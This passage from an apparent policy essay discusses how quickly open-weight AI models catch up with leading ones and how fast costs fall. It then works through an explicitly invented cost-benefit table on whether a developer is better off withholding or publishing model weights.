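The private tests may give the most realistic estimates, because developers that want attention have reason to prepare their models for public tests, whose questions can also end up in training data. All the estimates leave out unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than any of these figures.

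Even so, the lag is short compared with the time governments take to act. Raschka's figure of 177 days for Ergo is measured from the release of Fable 5, which the US government closed to foreigners three days later. Less than five months after that order, anyone could download a Chinese model with a higher overall score. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, at six or seven months, but the head start that Anthropic gave the members of Project Glasswing in April would still have run out by about November.

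Falling costs spread the ability further. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. If the cost of the attacks on Firefox fell at the same rate, any criminal could soon afford them. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer match the performance of frontier models within about a year. By then, a shortage of data-centre chips no longer limits who can use that level of ability. The same trend means that poor countries will soon be able to afford today's frontier ability without a subsidy.

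### An invented example: what a delay is worth

Withholding a model thus buys some months, during which both its benefits and its harms are delayed. Suppose that a developer has a model better than any open one and must decide whether to publish the weights. All these figures are invented:

- If the developer withholds the model, a competitor publishes a similar one six months later.
- Five million people in poorer countries would use services built on the model. Each would gain 20 cents a month more than from the best open model they already have, which makes $1 million a month in total.
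- Publishing the model raises the chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion by 0.05 percentage points a month. The expected extra harm is $0.5 million a month.

| Case | Benefit lost by waiting | Harm avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $6m | $3m | Publish |
| The model adds four times as much risk | $6m | $12m | Withhold |
| Competitor publishes after one month | $1m | $0.5m | Publish |
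| Defenders use the delay for repairs that prevent a further $5m of harm | $6m | $8m | Withhold |
| Hosted access gives users 80% of the benefit meanwhile | $1.2m | $3m | Withhold the weights, offer hosted access |
| The model also adds a one-in-a-million chance each month of an epidemic that costs $1 trillion | $6m | $9m | Withhold |

Doubling the delay before a model is released doubles both the benefit lost and the harm avoided, so it does not change which is larger. A longer delay can change that only if somebody uses the time to prepare, for example by repairing software or stocking vaccines. If nobody does, withholding the model mostly postpones the problem.

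The result also depends heavily on the monthly probability of an epidemic, which nobody can measure. If it is one in a million, withholding is better, but if it is one in ten million, the harm avoided falls to $3.6 million and publishing is better again. A trial with 153 novices cannot distinguish between these two probabilities. People who disagree about open-weight models often agree about the benefits but differ over a risk that is small and hard to estimate.

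Counting in dollars also hides who gains and who loses. Twenty cents a month is worth more to a family in rural Malawi than to one in Zurich, which is a reason to give the benefits extra weight. But the family in Malawi may also be more exposed to the harms, because its hospital may be the last to install security updates and its health system the least able to cope with an epidemic.

Hosted access looks like the best compromise in the table because it gives most users most of the benefit while the provider keeps control. But it works only for people who have a steady connection, whose country's law lets them send data abroad, and whom the provider's government allows to use the service. People who don't meet all three conditions lose the most when a developer withholds the weights.
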